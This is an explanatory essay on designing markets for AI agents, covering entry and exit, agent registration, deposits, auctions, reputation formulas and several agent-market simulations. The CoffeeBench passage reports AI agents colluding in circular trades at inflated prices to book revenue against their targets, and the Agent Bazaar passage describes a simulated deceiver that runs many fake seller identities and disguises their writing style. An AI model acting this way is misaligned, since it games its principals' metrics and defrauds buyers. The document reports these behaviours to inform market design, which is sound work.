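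An operator could find out which effect is stronger in its own market. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, one of the first attempts to measure the waste, uses data on advertising prices, stations and audiences in 135 US metropolitan areas. It estimates how total listening grows with the number of stations, which helps to separate new listeners from those who switched stations. The operator of a code-review market already has equivalent data, because it records every job and every bid.

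### When weak firms stay

Markets can also have too little exit. Amir and Lambson, in *Entry, Exit, and Imperfect Competition in the Long Run*, find that when firms cannot recover their entry costs and have some power over prices, markets tend to have too many firms entering and too few leaving. Governments often reduce exit further by supporting large firms in trouble.

*Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) estimates how such support affects growth. Its model has two types of firm, one better at innovating than the other. Good innovators can become poor ones, but not the reverse. Keeping a product on sale takes skilled workers, and so does research. A weak firm that stays open therefore does harm even if its customers are happy, because it employs people who could be inventing something elsewhere.

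They fitted the model to data on US firms from 1987 to 1997, and then used it to compare policies:

| Policy | Yearly growth | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.26% | None |
| Subsidy for incumbents' operating costs, worth 1% of GDP | 2.24% | −0.2% |
| Subsidy for new entrants, worth 1% of GDP | 2.25% | −1.6% |
| Subsidy for incumbents' research, worth 1% of GDP | 2.34% | +0.6% |
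| Best single tax on incumbents' operating costs | 2.54% | +1.4% |
| A planner who controls entry, exit and research | 2.94% | +4.5% |

The operating subsidy helps weak firms most, because they are closest to leaving the market. A tax on operating pushes them out and frees their skilled workers for research. The best rate is 69% of the fixed costs of staying open, or about 8% of revenue on average. The planner does better still because it can tell weak firms from good ones, whereas a tax falls on both. Subsidising newcomers does not help much, since it draws skilled workers away from good incumbents.

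In the same researchers' sample, output per worker rose by 26% over ten years, and the replacement of departing firms by new ones accounted for about 36% of that growth. Improvements within surviving firms equaled almost all of the growth, while shifts of workers among those firms subtracted about 35% of it. That last figure is fragile, because part of it changes sign when they look only at 1987 to 1992. In their model, entry and exit account for only 18% of growth, half the share in the data, so its policy estimates are probably rough.

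For AI agents, the scarce resource might be computing power instead of skilled labour. The same argument applies if a rich principal keeps a failing reviewer running on chips that a better one needs. Miller and Drexler proposed that software objects pay rent for memory, which would discourage this, as a tax on operation does. But if the reviewer uses almost no computing power when it has no work, keeping it does little harm.

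### Cheap copying

These models all describe human firms, so applying them to AI agents is mostly inference. The most obvious difference is that AI agents can be copied. When a firm can create another reviewer for almost nothing, a large part of the entry cost disappears, although the firm may still have to pay a deposit or advertise. In Hopenhayn's model, cheaper entry raises the exit threshold and speeds up turnover.

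In Mankiw and Whinston's model, as set-up costs approach zero, the number of unnecessary firms can grow without limit, but the waste disappears as long as competition pushes prices down to cost. If firms keep prices at the monopoly level, the waste in their example stays near 50% of the market's potential gains, because monopoly profit makes up half of those gains and newcomers keep arriving until they have spent all of it on set-up costs. With a monopoly profit of $1 million and a set-up cost of $10, 100,000 agents would enter. When agents are cheap to copy, an operator should therefore worry more about whether they keep prices high than about how many there are.

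Copying also undermines the assumption that each firm is small, since copies of one efficient agent could soon do most of the jobs in a market. Hadfield and Koh argue that agents may improve by training on data from their own work, and that a firm can copy each improvement to all of its agents. Costs would then fall as the firm grew, which favours concentration. They also describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which cheaper coordination causes a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries. The shift is a mathematical result, and nobody has yet seen AI agents cause it.

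Rivals may also be able to copy a reviewer's methods. In Aghion and Howitt's model, an innovator loses its market to something better. If a rival can instead reproduce the innovator's methods in six months, the innovator loses its profits just as quickly, but clients get a lower price without any new improvement. This is also an inference, and it depends on how well firms can hide their methods.

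Finally, firms can test an agent before they sell its services. A human consultancy has to win clients before it learns whether it is any good, whereas a software firm can run its code-review agent on 1,000 old code changes and compare the results with the faults that engineers later found. Much of the learning that Jovanovic describes could then take place before entry, and many bad agents would never reach the market. However, the quality of the test depends on the old cases, and new clients may have different problems.

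### Shared models

Competition can only select from what somebody has tried. Alchian's argument works because his travellers take different roads. If 1,000 people each pick one of 100 roads at random, the chance that nobody takes the only road with petrol is about 1 in 23,000. If they all follow the same advice, the chance is 99 in 100. Reviewers built on one model fall between these two cases, since their instructions and tools differ. But if the model cannot recognise a certain type of fault, competition among those reviewers may never produce a reviewer that can.

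Hopenhayn proves that, under certain assumptions about profits, when entrants vary more in productivity but have the same average, the exit threshold rises and turnover speeds up. A wider spread produces more outstanding firms, which make it harder for weak firms to survive. Shared models would presumably narrow the spread, making it easier for mediocre agents to stay in the market. Exact copying also removes the accidental innovation that Alchian expected from imperfect imitation, unless firms alter their copies on purpose.

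Shared AI models also violate the assumption that each firm's luck is independent. In Hopenhayn's model, thousands of separate successes and failures cancel out, so prices and the number of firms stay steady while individual firms enter and exit. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could push many reviewers below the exit threshold in the same week.

### Rapid model releases

When developers release better models every few months, firms have less time to learn how good their agents are. A reviewer's record on one model may be a poor guide to its performance on the next. Alchian noticed a general version of this problem. Trial and error works when firms can compare the results of different attempts, but in a changing environment they cannot tell whether a new method or new conditions changed the result. They may go bankrupt before they find out what works.

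Releases also raise the replacement rate. If they raise it from 0.2 to 2, the value of an innovation falls from 40 to 4.9 under Aghion and Howitt's formula. But AI agents may also earn money faster, so investment need not collapse. If profit also rises tenfold, from 10 to 100 a year, the innovation is worth 100 ÷ 2.05, or about 49. AI may also make innovation cheaper. Hadfield and Koh note that modern growth models predict explosive growth from automated research, unless the returns to research fall steeply.

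Some of what a firm builds remains useful after the model underneath it is replaced. Instructions tuned to the quirks of one model might last six months, while good test cases might be useful for five years with any model. If each brings in 10 a year, the instructions are worth 4.9 today and the test cases 40. Rapid releases should therefore push firms to invest in longer-lasting assets such as test cases, customer relationships and private data. A newcomer can rent the latest model as easily as any other firm, but it may not be able to rent these assets.

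## Who may enter: identity, registration, certification and deposits

A firm using a rented model can set up a code-reviewing agent in an afternoon and make a thousand copies a few minutes later. The market operator has to decide which of them may bid. Most proposals for admitting agents involve roughly the same steps. The operator identifies the agent, links it to a person or company that a court can hold liable, tests it, limits what it may do, takes a deposit, and later renews or withdraws its approval. Payment companies have put the most into practice, but mainly for identity and permission to spend. Most of the other steps are still theoretical, apart from a few simulations.

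### What counts as one agent

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity identifies the agent itself, a set of AI processes that lasts over time and pursues coherent goals. Thin identity is enough for billing someone. An operator that wants to influence agents directly, by banning them or taking their money, also needs to know which processes belong to which agent.

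Suppose a firm runs 17 copies of a reviewer and one of them pads its reports. Banning that copy achieves little if all 17 work towards the same goals, because the other 16 take over its jobs. But if each copy pursues only its own success, banning all 17 punishes 16 that did nothing wrong. Researchers cannot read an agent's goals by inspecting its weights, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Agents also change gradually. A reviewer may get new weights in March, new instructions in May and a new memory in June, with no obvious moment at which it becomes a different agent.

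A market can settle the count by decree. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated 16 providers of route planning, copied each one once, and had eight clients post 64 tasks. They ran the same market under three rules:

| Rule for copies | Who owes the work | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy is a new supplier | The copy | 40 |
| The original's owner licenses the copied skill | A temporary process with no account | 24 |
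| Each copy is a successor to the original | The original and its copy jointly | 40 |

The routes and completion times were identical in all three runs. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show which rule works best when an agent fails or cheats. But the first rule has a weakness, because it counts a copy as a new supplier and so lets it start with a clean record.

Arbel and colleagues propose letting AI agents group themselves into "algorithmic corporations", companies that humans own and AIs run. The AIs that control such a company's money have good reason to keep out any AI with different goals, because it might waste the money. Companies whose AIs have conflicting goals would tend to go broke, so the survivors should be those that respond sensibly to fines. Nobody has tested this prediction.

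### Tying the agent to an owner

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that even an agent that follows its instructions perfectly gives its trading partners no assurance that any human will answer for those instructions.

A company that does business in a US state must name someone at a known address who can accept legal papers, so a creditor can sue it without tracing the shareholders. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) calls for similar registration of AI agents that is public, durable and traceable. Private registries can manage dealings among their members, but they cannot help an outsider harmed by an agent.

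*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) also starts from company law and proposes three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and some legal protections. Full registration adds a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the agent's side does not, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read. To attract owners, Werbach proposes limited liability, so they would risk only what they had put in, although courts could still reach their other assets in cases of abuse, as they can with companies. The registry would also give insurers the information they need to price an agent's risk, and Werbach expects registration and insurance to reinforce each other without a government mandate.

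Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration is enough. People can be harmed by agents they never chose to deal with, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Dishonest agents will present false credentials, buyers of illegal goods prefer anonymity, and many honest businesses would rather skip a check that costs them money. They would therefore require agents to register and businesses to verify them, and would make a business that fails to check share the liability. Werbach's incentives may be enough for code review, where clients can refuse to hire an unregistered reviewer, but they look much weaker where agents can harm strangers. Limited liability attracts owners partly by moving losses onto other people, so the bond has to be large enough to cover those losses.

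The check could be quick. In the registry that Arbel and colleagues describe, each agent has a public key, a code that lets anyone confirm that a message came from the holder of a matching secret key. The reviewer signs its bid, and the client's software looks up the key. Arbel and colleagues expect the lookup to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Web browsers verify websites in much the same way. Clients don't need to know the owner's name. AI Frontiers compares such identifiers to vehicle licence plates, which strangers can read but only a registry can trace to a person.

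Werbach would build the registry on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues prefer ordinary software, because the best-known blockchains are designed to work anonymously and without government, whereas the registry they propose is meant to help the state find people.

### Standards in use in late 2026

The payment industry calls its version of these checks "Know Your Agent", after the identity checks that banks run on customers. In September 2026 the payments company Ant International agreed with Visa and Mastercard to make their systems for agents work together, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026). Their framework links each agent to a validated operator and provides for shared certification requirements and continuous monitoring.

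Mastercard's Agent Pay verifies that the buyer authorised the agent and shows the shop and the buyer's bank that an agent is involved. A companion system, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted. Shopify's checkout service, Shop Pay, already uses Agent Pay, but Mastercard's chief executive still describes the whole field as a patchwork, The Paypers reports. On 18 November, Visa extended its testing programme to merchants and payment providers, with more than 140 participants, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*.

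Common standards are further behind:

- The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in, set up working groups on agent authentication and payments in April. Google and Mastercard contributed their own designs as a starting point, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes specifications that are still in development.
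- EMVCo, which six card networks own, published a draft on 1 September for recording what a consumer has allowed an agent to buy. It creates no new requirements for subscription merchants yet, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. EMVCo lists Know Your Agent features only as something it may consider.
- The stablecoin firm Rain, Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other companies formed yet another group in August to standardise authorisation, as Adams (2026), in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, reports.

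Outside the card networks, Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, is promoting an open identity standard that no technology giant would own. Several unnamed cloud companies are testing it, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specifies blockchain registries in which each agent's identity is a token that its holder can transfer. Transfers are convenient when a business changes owners, but they could also let a cheat buy an honest agent's identity along with its good record.

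These schemes mostly establish who is acting and with whose permission. A client learns little from them about whether a reviewer reviews code well.

### Tests and permissions

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent and any agents it creates must have a known owner. An overseer who shuts an agent down must be able to stop any work it has delegated to others. Certificates would show that an agent resists attack. Insurers could also limit entry by refusing to cover agents that lack sufficient controls.

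Tomašev and colleagues would tie an agent's permissions to its registered role. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, proposes a more detailed scheme that bases access on verified properties of the agent. Donnat splits autonomy into eight parts: perception, modelling, planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration of other agents, memory and learning. With a single autonomy score, two agents could be rated the same although they can do very different kinds of damage. For example, one reviewing agent might plan freely but need a human to send its report, while another follows a fixed script and sends everything itself.

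Donnat proposes six gates on the market's side that regulators can open, close or make conditional. The last column of the table below shows how an operator might set them for a code reviewer.

| Gate | What it controls | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Ownership, contracts and liability | The firm is bound by every job the agent accepts |
| Financial | Payments, accounts and credit | The agent can receive fees but not borrow |
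| Digital | Platforms, data and communications | It can read submitted code but not change it |
| Physical | Machines and logistics | Closed |
| Resources | Computing power and energy | Fixed monthly quota |
| Labour market | Which work agents may compete for | Code review only |

The legal gate comes first because the others can apply only to a recognised participant. The risk of opening one gate also depends on the others. A reviewer that can earn fees poses little danger of uncontrolled growth if its computing quota is fixed, but if it can also buy unlimited computing power, it could spend its earnings on more copies of itself. Donnat offers a vocabulary for writing such rules but has not tested any particular combination.

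### When safety costs money

Suppose a careful reviewer runs an extra security check that costs $3 a job and reduces the client's expected losses from $10 to $2. The client would pay $3 to save $8. But a client who cannot tell careful reviewers from careless ones will choose the cheaper bid. The careful reviewer then loses work because of its check, a problem economists call adverse selection.

In this example, a trustworthy safety certificate of the kind that Tomašev and colleagues propose is worth up to $8 a job to the client. After paying for the check, the careful reviewer has $5 a job left to spend on proving that it did the check. If certification costs $5,000 a year, a firm with 10,000 jobs pays 50 cents a job and keeps $4.50 of that $5. A firm with 200 jobs pays $25 a job and cannot recover the cost, however careful it is. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules that take account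 of a firm's size, and an operator could set certification fees the same way.

A certificate loses value if careless agents can get one, and a certifier that applicants pay has a reason to be lenient. Hadfield proposes a regulatory market, in which the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private firms that compete to certify companies. A certifier keeps its licence only if its methods achieve that outcome. This works best where the government can measure results, and subtle flaws in reviewed code are harder to measure than road accidents.

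Clients will not pay for safety that benefits only other people, even if certification is perfect. If faulty code leaks the personal data of a client's customers and the client bears none of the cost, an extra check to prevent the leak is worth nothing to the client. The operator then has to require every reviewer to do the check, so that rivals cannot undercut careful reviewers by skipping it.

### Why cheap identities defeat reputation

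A bad record hurts an agent only as long as the agent has to keep it. Under AI-Work's scoring rule, a reviewer with a reputation of 0.8 that bids $40 ties with a reviewer with a reputation of 0.3 that bids about $9. The poor record therefore costs its owner about $31 on a job. If a new account starts at 0.8, the owner can avoid that loss by opening one, so the record deters cheating only to the extent that a new account is expensive or slow to obtain.

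An operator could instead start every newcomer at a low reputation. But a newcomer that starts at 0.5 has to bid less than $20 to beat the established reviewer's $40, so honest newcomers would have to charge less because they might be cheats returning under new identities.

One party can also run many accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The accounts can praise one another, and a client who rejects one may unknowingly hire another. This used to take a lot of human effort, but AI agents can now create identities in bulk, pass checks with generated documents and fake a trading history, as the American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* warns.

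In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated such an attack in a used-car market. Twelve sellers offered cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Language models wrote the advertisements, chose whether to buy, and reviewed the sellers. Depending on the run, a single deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the twelve seller identities. It sold only poor cars, worth about $5,000 each, but advertised them as better ones, varying the writing style so that the listings did not look related. A car in good condition cost at least $27,500, so a buyer who paid that price for one of the deceiver's cars lost about $22,500. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the deceiver's identities fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new one, which started at 0.8.

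With three false identities, the deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it ran three-quarters of the sellers but took only 10% to 17% of the revenue, depending on which of three models did the buying, so buyers were evidently suspicious. Bids fell from about ten a round to six. This may be because buyers lost trust or because there were only three honest sellers left instead of nine.

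Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while those of the false identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers could see this gap but did not use it consistently. Karten and colleagues then told buyers to be sceptical by comparing each price with the normal range for the claimed quality, checking it against the seller's reputation and looking for patterns across listings. With six false identities, these instructions cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% and left trading volume much the same. Buyers went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even.

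They also trained a small model to be a sceptical buyer. It detected 92% of the false identities, up from 88% before training, but still bought from them 11% of the time. They ran each setting in the main experiment only three times, and false identities cost the deceiver nothing. The results therefore show what wary buyers can do on their own, but not how much registration or deposits would add.

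### How large a deposit must be

Deposits give a cheat something to lose even when its reputation is worthless. Suppose an agent gains *G* by cheating and the operator detects cheating with probability *p*. If the operator catches the agent, it takes the deposit *D*, but the agent keeps the gain. Cheating then earns *G* − *pD* on average, so it does not pay when

*D* ≥ *G* ÷ *p*

If cheating gains $100 and has a 25% chance of being detected, it takes a deposit of $400 to deter it. If the operator can also take back the gain, $300 is enough. Better inspection that raises the chance of detection to 80% reduces the deposit to $125, even if the cheat keeps the gain.

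The deposit also has to reflect how many jobs an agent holds at once. Suppose an agent can gain $100 by cheating on each of ten jobs, or $1,000 in total. If each job has an independent 25% chance of detection, the operator will catch at least one about 94% of the time, so a single deposit of about $1,060 deters the agent. If the owner spreads the jobs over ten accounts that the operator cannot connect, the operator needs $400 from each, or $4,000 in total. Knowing who owns the accounts therefore lets the operator ask honest firms for much less. The operator should also keep each deposit for some time after an agent leaves, or a cheat could withdraw its money before the complaints arrive.

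Deposits burden small and new firms most. A start-up with $2,000 to spare can take only five jobs at a time if each needs a $400 deposit. An established reviewer that would lose a reputation worth $400 needs no deposit, so even an operator that sets deposits fairly will ask more of newcomers. In the used-car market, a gain of $22,500 and a 25% chance of detection would require a $90,000 deposit. A large dealer that borrows the money at 5% would pay $4,500 a year in interest, while a start-up that borrows at 25% would pay $22,500. Werbach's surety bond could spare newcomers from locking up so much cash, but the company issuing it will probably charge more to a firm with no record.

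Mistakes add to the burden on honest reviewers, who lose an average of $4 a job if the operator wrongly takes a $400 deposit on one honest job in a hundred. To limit the problem, Tomašev and colleagues would require deposits only for high-consequence tasks. They would also require an independent AI overseer to verify malice or negligence before the money went to the injured party or an insurance pool.

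Pearson argues in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that money can restrain an agent only if the agent has a persistent identity, values money highly and faces a legal system that can credibly threaten its assets. When a firm puts up the deposit, the firm could lose it, so it has a reason to correct a reviewer that cheats, even if the reviewer is indifferent to money.

### Renewing approval

Approval goes out of date when an agent changes or the tests improve. Tomašev and colleagues want periodic recertification, and the registry that Arbel and colleagues propose could give each permission an end date and a limit, such as contracts of up to $10,000 in one market. For a code reviewer, a change of model is the natural time for a new test. But if each test costs $5,000 and better models appear every few months, a small firm may keep an older, less safe model to avoid the fee. The operator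 could reduce this problem by running a short test after each update and the full test only on agents that do badly.

Hadfield points out that registration can work as an "off-switch" if the law obliges trading partners to check it. Once the government revokes an agent's registration, law-abiding businesses stop dealing with the agent and it loses most of its economic value. Businesses would need to repeat the check, though, because a client that verified its AI reviewer's registration only in January would go on paying the reviewer after the government revoked the registration in March.

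## How trades are made: auctions, contracts and disputes

Registration and payment standards specify who an agent is and how much it may spend, but they don't determine which agent gets a job or at what price. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls this allocation step the missing layer in the systems companies are building for agent commerce.

Trading rules affect how the same traders behave. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that making each agent well-behaved may not be enough if the market rewards bad behaviour. They cite Gode and Sunder (1993), who showed that some market-wide results come from the rules of trade even when the traders are extremely simple.

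### Three bids for one job

Suppose three code reviewers could do the same job at a cost of $15, $20 and $28. Each names a price in a sealed bid, so none of them sees the others' prices, and the lowest bid wins. In a first-price auction, the winner receives the price it bid. In a second-price auction, it receives the second-lowest bid. If the two more expensive reviewers bid their costs, the cheapest one faces these results:

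| Its bid | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | Wins, receives $20, gains $5 | Wins, receives $12, loses $3 |
| $15 (its true cost) | Wins, receives $20, gains $5 | Wins, receives $15, gains nothing |
| $19 | Wins, receives $20, gains $5 | Wins, receives $19, gains $4 |
| $22 | Does not win | Does not win |

In the second-price auction, the reviewer's bid affects whether it wins the job but not how much it is paid. Bidding above cost can only make it lose a profitable job. Bidding below cost changes the result only if a rival has bid less than the reviewer's $15 cost, and then the reviewer wins a job that pays less than it costs. So the reviewer does best to bid its true cost, whatever its rivals do.

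In the first-price auction, a reviewer that bids its true cost earns nothing, so it has to bid higher and guess how much higher it can go. Suppose each reviewer knows only that its rivals' costs are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $30. If all three bid as well as they can, auction theory gives

bid = cost + ($30 − cost) ÷ 3

where 3 is the number of bidders. The reviewers then bid $20, about $23.33 and about $28.67. The client pays $20, the same as in the second-price auction. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but under these assumptions the two auctions do cost the client the same on average. William Vickrey published this kind of comparison in 1961. The first-price auction is riskier when bidders guess badly. If the cheapest reviewer overestimates its rivals' costs and bids $24, the job goes to a reviewer that is more expensive to run.

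### Bidders with a common owner or model

The case for honest bidding assumes that every bidder acts for itself. If one firm owns both the $15 and the $20 reviewer, it can keep the $20 reviewer out of the second-price auction. The second-lowest bid is then $28, so the firm gains $13 instead of $5 without guessing anyone's costs.

Bidders also have to trust the operator. An operator that favours the client could invent a bid of $15.01 and save the client almost $5. This trick doesn't work in a first-price auction, where the winner knows what it should receive.

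Bidders that share a model can also misjudge their costs in the same way, which breaks the assumption that their errors are independent. Suppose all three reviewers run on a model that underestimates the cost of jobs in an obscure programming language, and they all bid about $15 for work that costs $25. Independent errors would spread the bids out, and a careful bidder that saw past results would learn to add a margin, but here the bids are too close together to show that one is needed.

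Agents may also be more willing to make a bad deal with certain models. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation of the coffee trade, two agents ran competing roasters, each with a target based only on revenue. An agent running GPT-6 Astra proposed a circular trade on the first day. When GPT-6 Astra also ran the other roaster, the two agents made such a trade in every run. Each sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 of revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused, despite having the same target. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash also accepted in most runs, so sharing a model doesn't fully explain the trades.

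Two GPT-6 Astra agents also made circular trades when their target was net income and the simulation did not revalue inventory at the end of the period. Each roaster could book a profit on its sale while keeping the overpriced coffee it had bought on its books at the price it had paid. An operator could remove this incentive by valuing the coffee at its market price.

### Continuous trading and batches

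A sealed auction has a deadline, but many financial markets match orders continuously. Suppose a seller offers an hour of computing time at $10, and news then raises its value to $12. The fastest agent can buy it at $10 before the seller withdraws the offer. Inverso and colleagues explain that continuous markets reward speed because they process orders by price and then by time of arrival.

A frequent batch auction instead collects all orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. Several agents that noticed the news would then have to outbid one another, pushing the price towards $12. The disadvantage is that prices no longer adjust continuously.

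A market can also remove the advantage of speed by choosing at random which agent acts next. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) does this in a simulated market where each buyer wants one unit and each seller has one. A buyer that offers at least the lowest asking price trades immediately at that price. If it offers less but beats the best existing bid, its offer becomes the new best bid. Any other offer has no effect.

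*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) tested batch trading in a simulated market for contracts on dataset releases. Some traders were slow, and others had strong or weak agents acting for them. Across 40 simulated worlds, batch trading turned the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2. Without slow traders, continuous and batch trading gave the same results. In six further worlds, where Claude models read the news for the agents, batch trading still improved the market's overall score. It no longer protected the slow traders, however, so an operator cannot assume that it will protect them in every market.

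### Matching, reputation and pay in AI-Work

AI-Work, the simulated gig platform, fills many jobs at once. In each round, an agent either trains to improve a skill or submits a ranked list of jobs it wants, with a price for each. Each job goes provisionally to the bidder with the highest score for price and reputation. An agent offered more jobs than it can take keeps the ones it ranked highest, and the rest go to their next-best bidders. The process stops when every job is held by an agent or has no bidders left. This is the version of deferred acceptance that favours clients.

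Under these rules, agents could earn similar amounts with different bidding strategies. GPT-OSS-120B won 93% of the time, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget, and earned $727. GPT-5's winning bids averaged 74% of the budget. It won only 59% of the time but earned $703.

An agent has a separate reputation for each type of task. After a job of quality *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform updates two running totals:

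good evidence = λ × old good evidence + *y*

bad evidence = λ × old bad evidence + (1 − *y*)

and then calculates

reputation = (good evidence + *W* × average) ÷ (good evidence + bad evidence + *W*)

Here λ determines how quickly old jobs lose importance, "average" is the typical performance across the market, and *W* is the weight given to that average. In one of their tests, Chiu and colleagues set λ to 0.85 and *W* to 1. With those values and a market average of 0.6, a newcomer with no past jobs has a reputation of 0.6. A first job of quality 0.9 raises it to 0.75, and a second of quality 0.2 lowers it to about 0.55.

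An agent with a long record of jobs at 0.9 has a reputation of about 0.86. If it fails a job completely, its reputation drops to about 0.74, but ten more jobs at 0.9 restore about four-fifths of the loss. The formula lets an agent recover whether it failed by accident or cheated. A below-average agent could do better still by opening a new account, which starts at the average.

Chiu and colleagues then changed what agents could see while keeping the jobs and agents the same. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, prices kept falling, and agents spent less time training. Clients gain from lower prices at first, but less training could lead to worse work later. Open auctions have a similar effect in human online labour markets, where they intensify price competition and lower pay.

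Another experiment compared two ways for clients to pay. Under a flat fee, an agent that wins a job at $40 receives $40 however well it does the work. Under performance pay, it receives its price multiplied by quality, so work of quality 0.7 earns $28. Agents trained more over time under performance pay, and the benefit to the market as a whole rose. But performance pay needs an accurate measure of quality. The simulation has one because it generates the quality itself, whereas a client who receives a short list of defects from a code reviewer may not know whether the code is sound or the reviewer was careless.

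### When quality is hard to verify

A contract cannot usefully tie payment to something nobody can check. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a simulated market called Diagon around this problem. It has 25 agents from five model families (DeepSeek, GLM, GPT, Gemini and Claude). Each agent starts with $1 and specialises in one of five fields, such as coding or data science. The agents all make their trading decisions with low-priced models, so the most capable models might behave differently.

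In every round, each agent receives two tasks that it must offer to the others. Agents that want the work submit sealed bids with a price and a short proposal. The buyer chooses a winner or rejects every bid. The reward for a task rises by 15% each time it goes unfilled. The winner decides how much computing to use and sends a temporary AI worker to do the job. The tasks come from existing tests and include software problems and database queries, so the researchers can score the results, but the buyer has to rely on its own judgement.

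The buyer then chooses to pay between 50% and 100% of the agreed price. The percentage goes into both agents' public records, so that others can avoid contractors that do careless work and buyers that underpay. New agents start with no record and a score of zero. Agents can still trade with partners that have bad records.

After 24 rounds, agents in the market had an average wealth of about $166, 3.2 times the average of about $51 in a comparison group whose agents did all their own tasks. Wealth was also more evenly spread in the market, although a few successful agents won a disproportionate share of the contracts.

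Much of the difference in wealth may come from how Diagon pays agents. Under its published formulas, a buyer in the market collects the full reward for a task even if the contractor fails. An agent that does its own task collects the reward multiplied by its score, which averaged 0.46. The market would therefore bring in about twice as much money before costs, even if both groups did equally good work. Work quality is a fairer comparison, and it improved less than wealth did. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.55, and the success rate from 50% to 59%.

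Jobs also have to be large enough to cover the cost of trading. When Liu and colleagues cut jobs to a tenth of their original size, the market collapsed because agents spent more on deciding what to bid and whom to hire than they could earn from the work. The operator of a code-review market might therefore set a fixed price for very small jobs and auction only larger ones.

#### What the disputes were about

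About 42% of transactions in Diagon ended in a dispute, which here means only that the buyer paid less than 95% of the agreed price. No court or arbiter heard the case. Most of these disputes concerned poor work, as the average payments suggest:

| Score of the work | Number of transactions | Average share of the price paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 718 | 59% |
| 1–49% | 78 | 67% |
| 50–99% | 358 | 87% |
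| 100% | 803 | 98% |

Buyers disputed 14% of the 1,161 jobs that scored at least 50%. These roughly 160 disputes made up only about a fifth of all disputes. Buyers also missed some failures, paying the full price or close to it for roughly one in six of the jobs that scored below 50%. The dispute rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how fair the market was. It could rise, for example, if buyers became better at spotting bad work.

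A contractor's chance of fair treatment depended partly on the buyer's model. GLM buyers disputed 16.7% of adequate work, while GPT buyers disputed 2%. Two-sided reputation was meant to expose unfair buyers, but it records only the payment. If a buyer pays 60% of the price, both parties' records get worse, and an outsider cannot tell whether the work was bad or the buyer underpaid for good work. An honest buyer that keeps hiring poor contractors may therefore appear unfair.

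The payment rule also gives contractors a reason to do careless work. On a $40 review, perfect work would earn about $39.20 at Diagon's average rates, and failed work about $23.60. A reviewer that saved more than $15.60 by being careless would make more money on that job but damage its reputation.

Buyers have an even stronger incentive to cheat, because they could save $20 on the same job by always paying the minimum. They mostly didn't, and paid almost the full price for perfect work. They may have been protecting their reputations, or following habits the models learned in training. The experiment never removed reputation while keeping the rest of the market in place, so its results can't separate these explanations. Agents with better reputations ended up richer, but good work could have caused both the reputations and the wealth.

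#### Paying for evidence

Liu and colleagues conclude that operators should spend more on checking work than on making agents more capable. How operators pay for checks also matters. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, agents called monitors gathered evidence about whether the event in each contract had happened. When monitors earned money for each report, they filed many repeated reports, and the average number of contracts settled wrongly in each simulated world rose from 0.80 to 2.22. A code-review market that paid per defect could similarly encourage reviewers to pad their reports.

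Better rewards for evidence can also increase the advantage of having a better agent, because good information is valuable mainly to an agent that can use it. In the six worlds where Claude models read the news, people represented by the stronger model, Sonnet, earned 12.5 more per episode than those represented by the weaker Haiku when monitors earned money for new evidence. When monitors earned money for every report, the gap was only 2.9 and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

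### Choosing among offers

Diagon's buyers choose from bids that arrive together. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, each buyer's agent instead searched a directory of sellers, sent them questions, received offers and paid for one. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents looked for meals or building contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent.

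A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. For example, a customer might want empanadas and free parking. If the usual price was $20, a suitable meal was worth $40 in the simulation, so buying one for $18 left the customer $22 better off. Buying a $15 meal from a restaurant with no parking left the customer $15 worse off.

Leading commercial models using an ordinary keyword search did better than two simple rules: choosing at random among restaurants that served the right food, and choosing the cheapest of them without checking for parking. When the simulation gave the agents the three best matches directly, some came close to the best possible result. The agents were therefore fairly good at questioning sellers and comparing a few suitable offers, but had more trouble finding those sellers.

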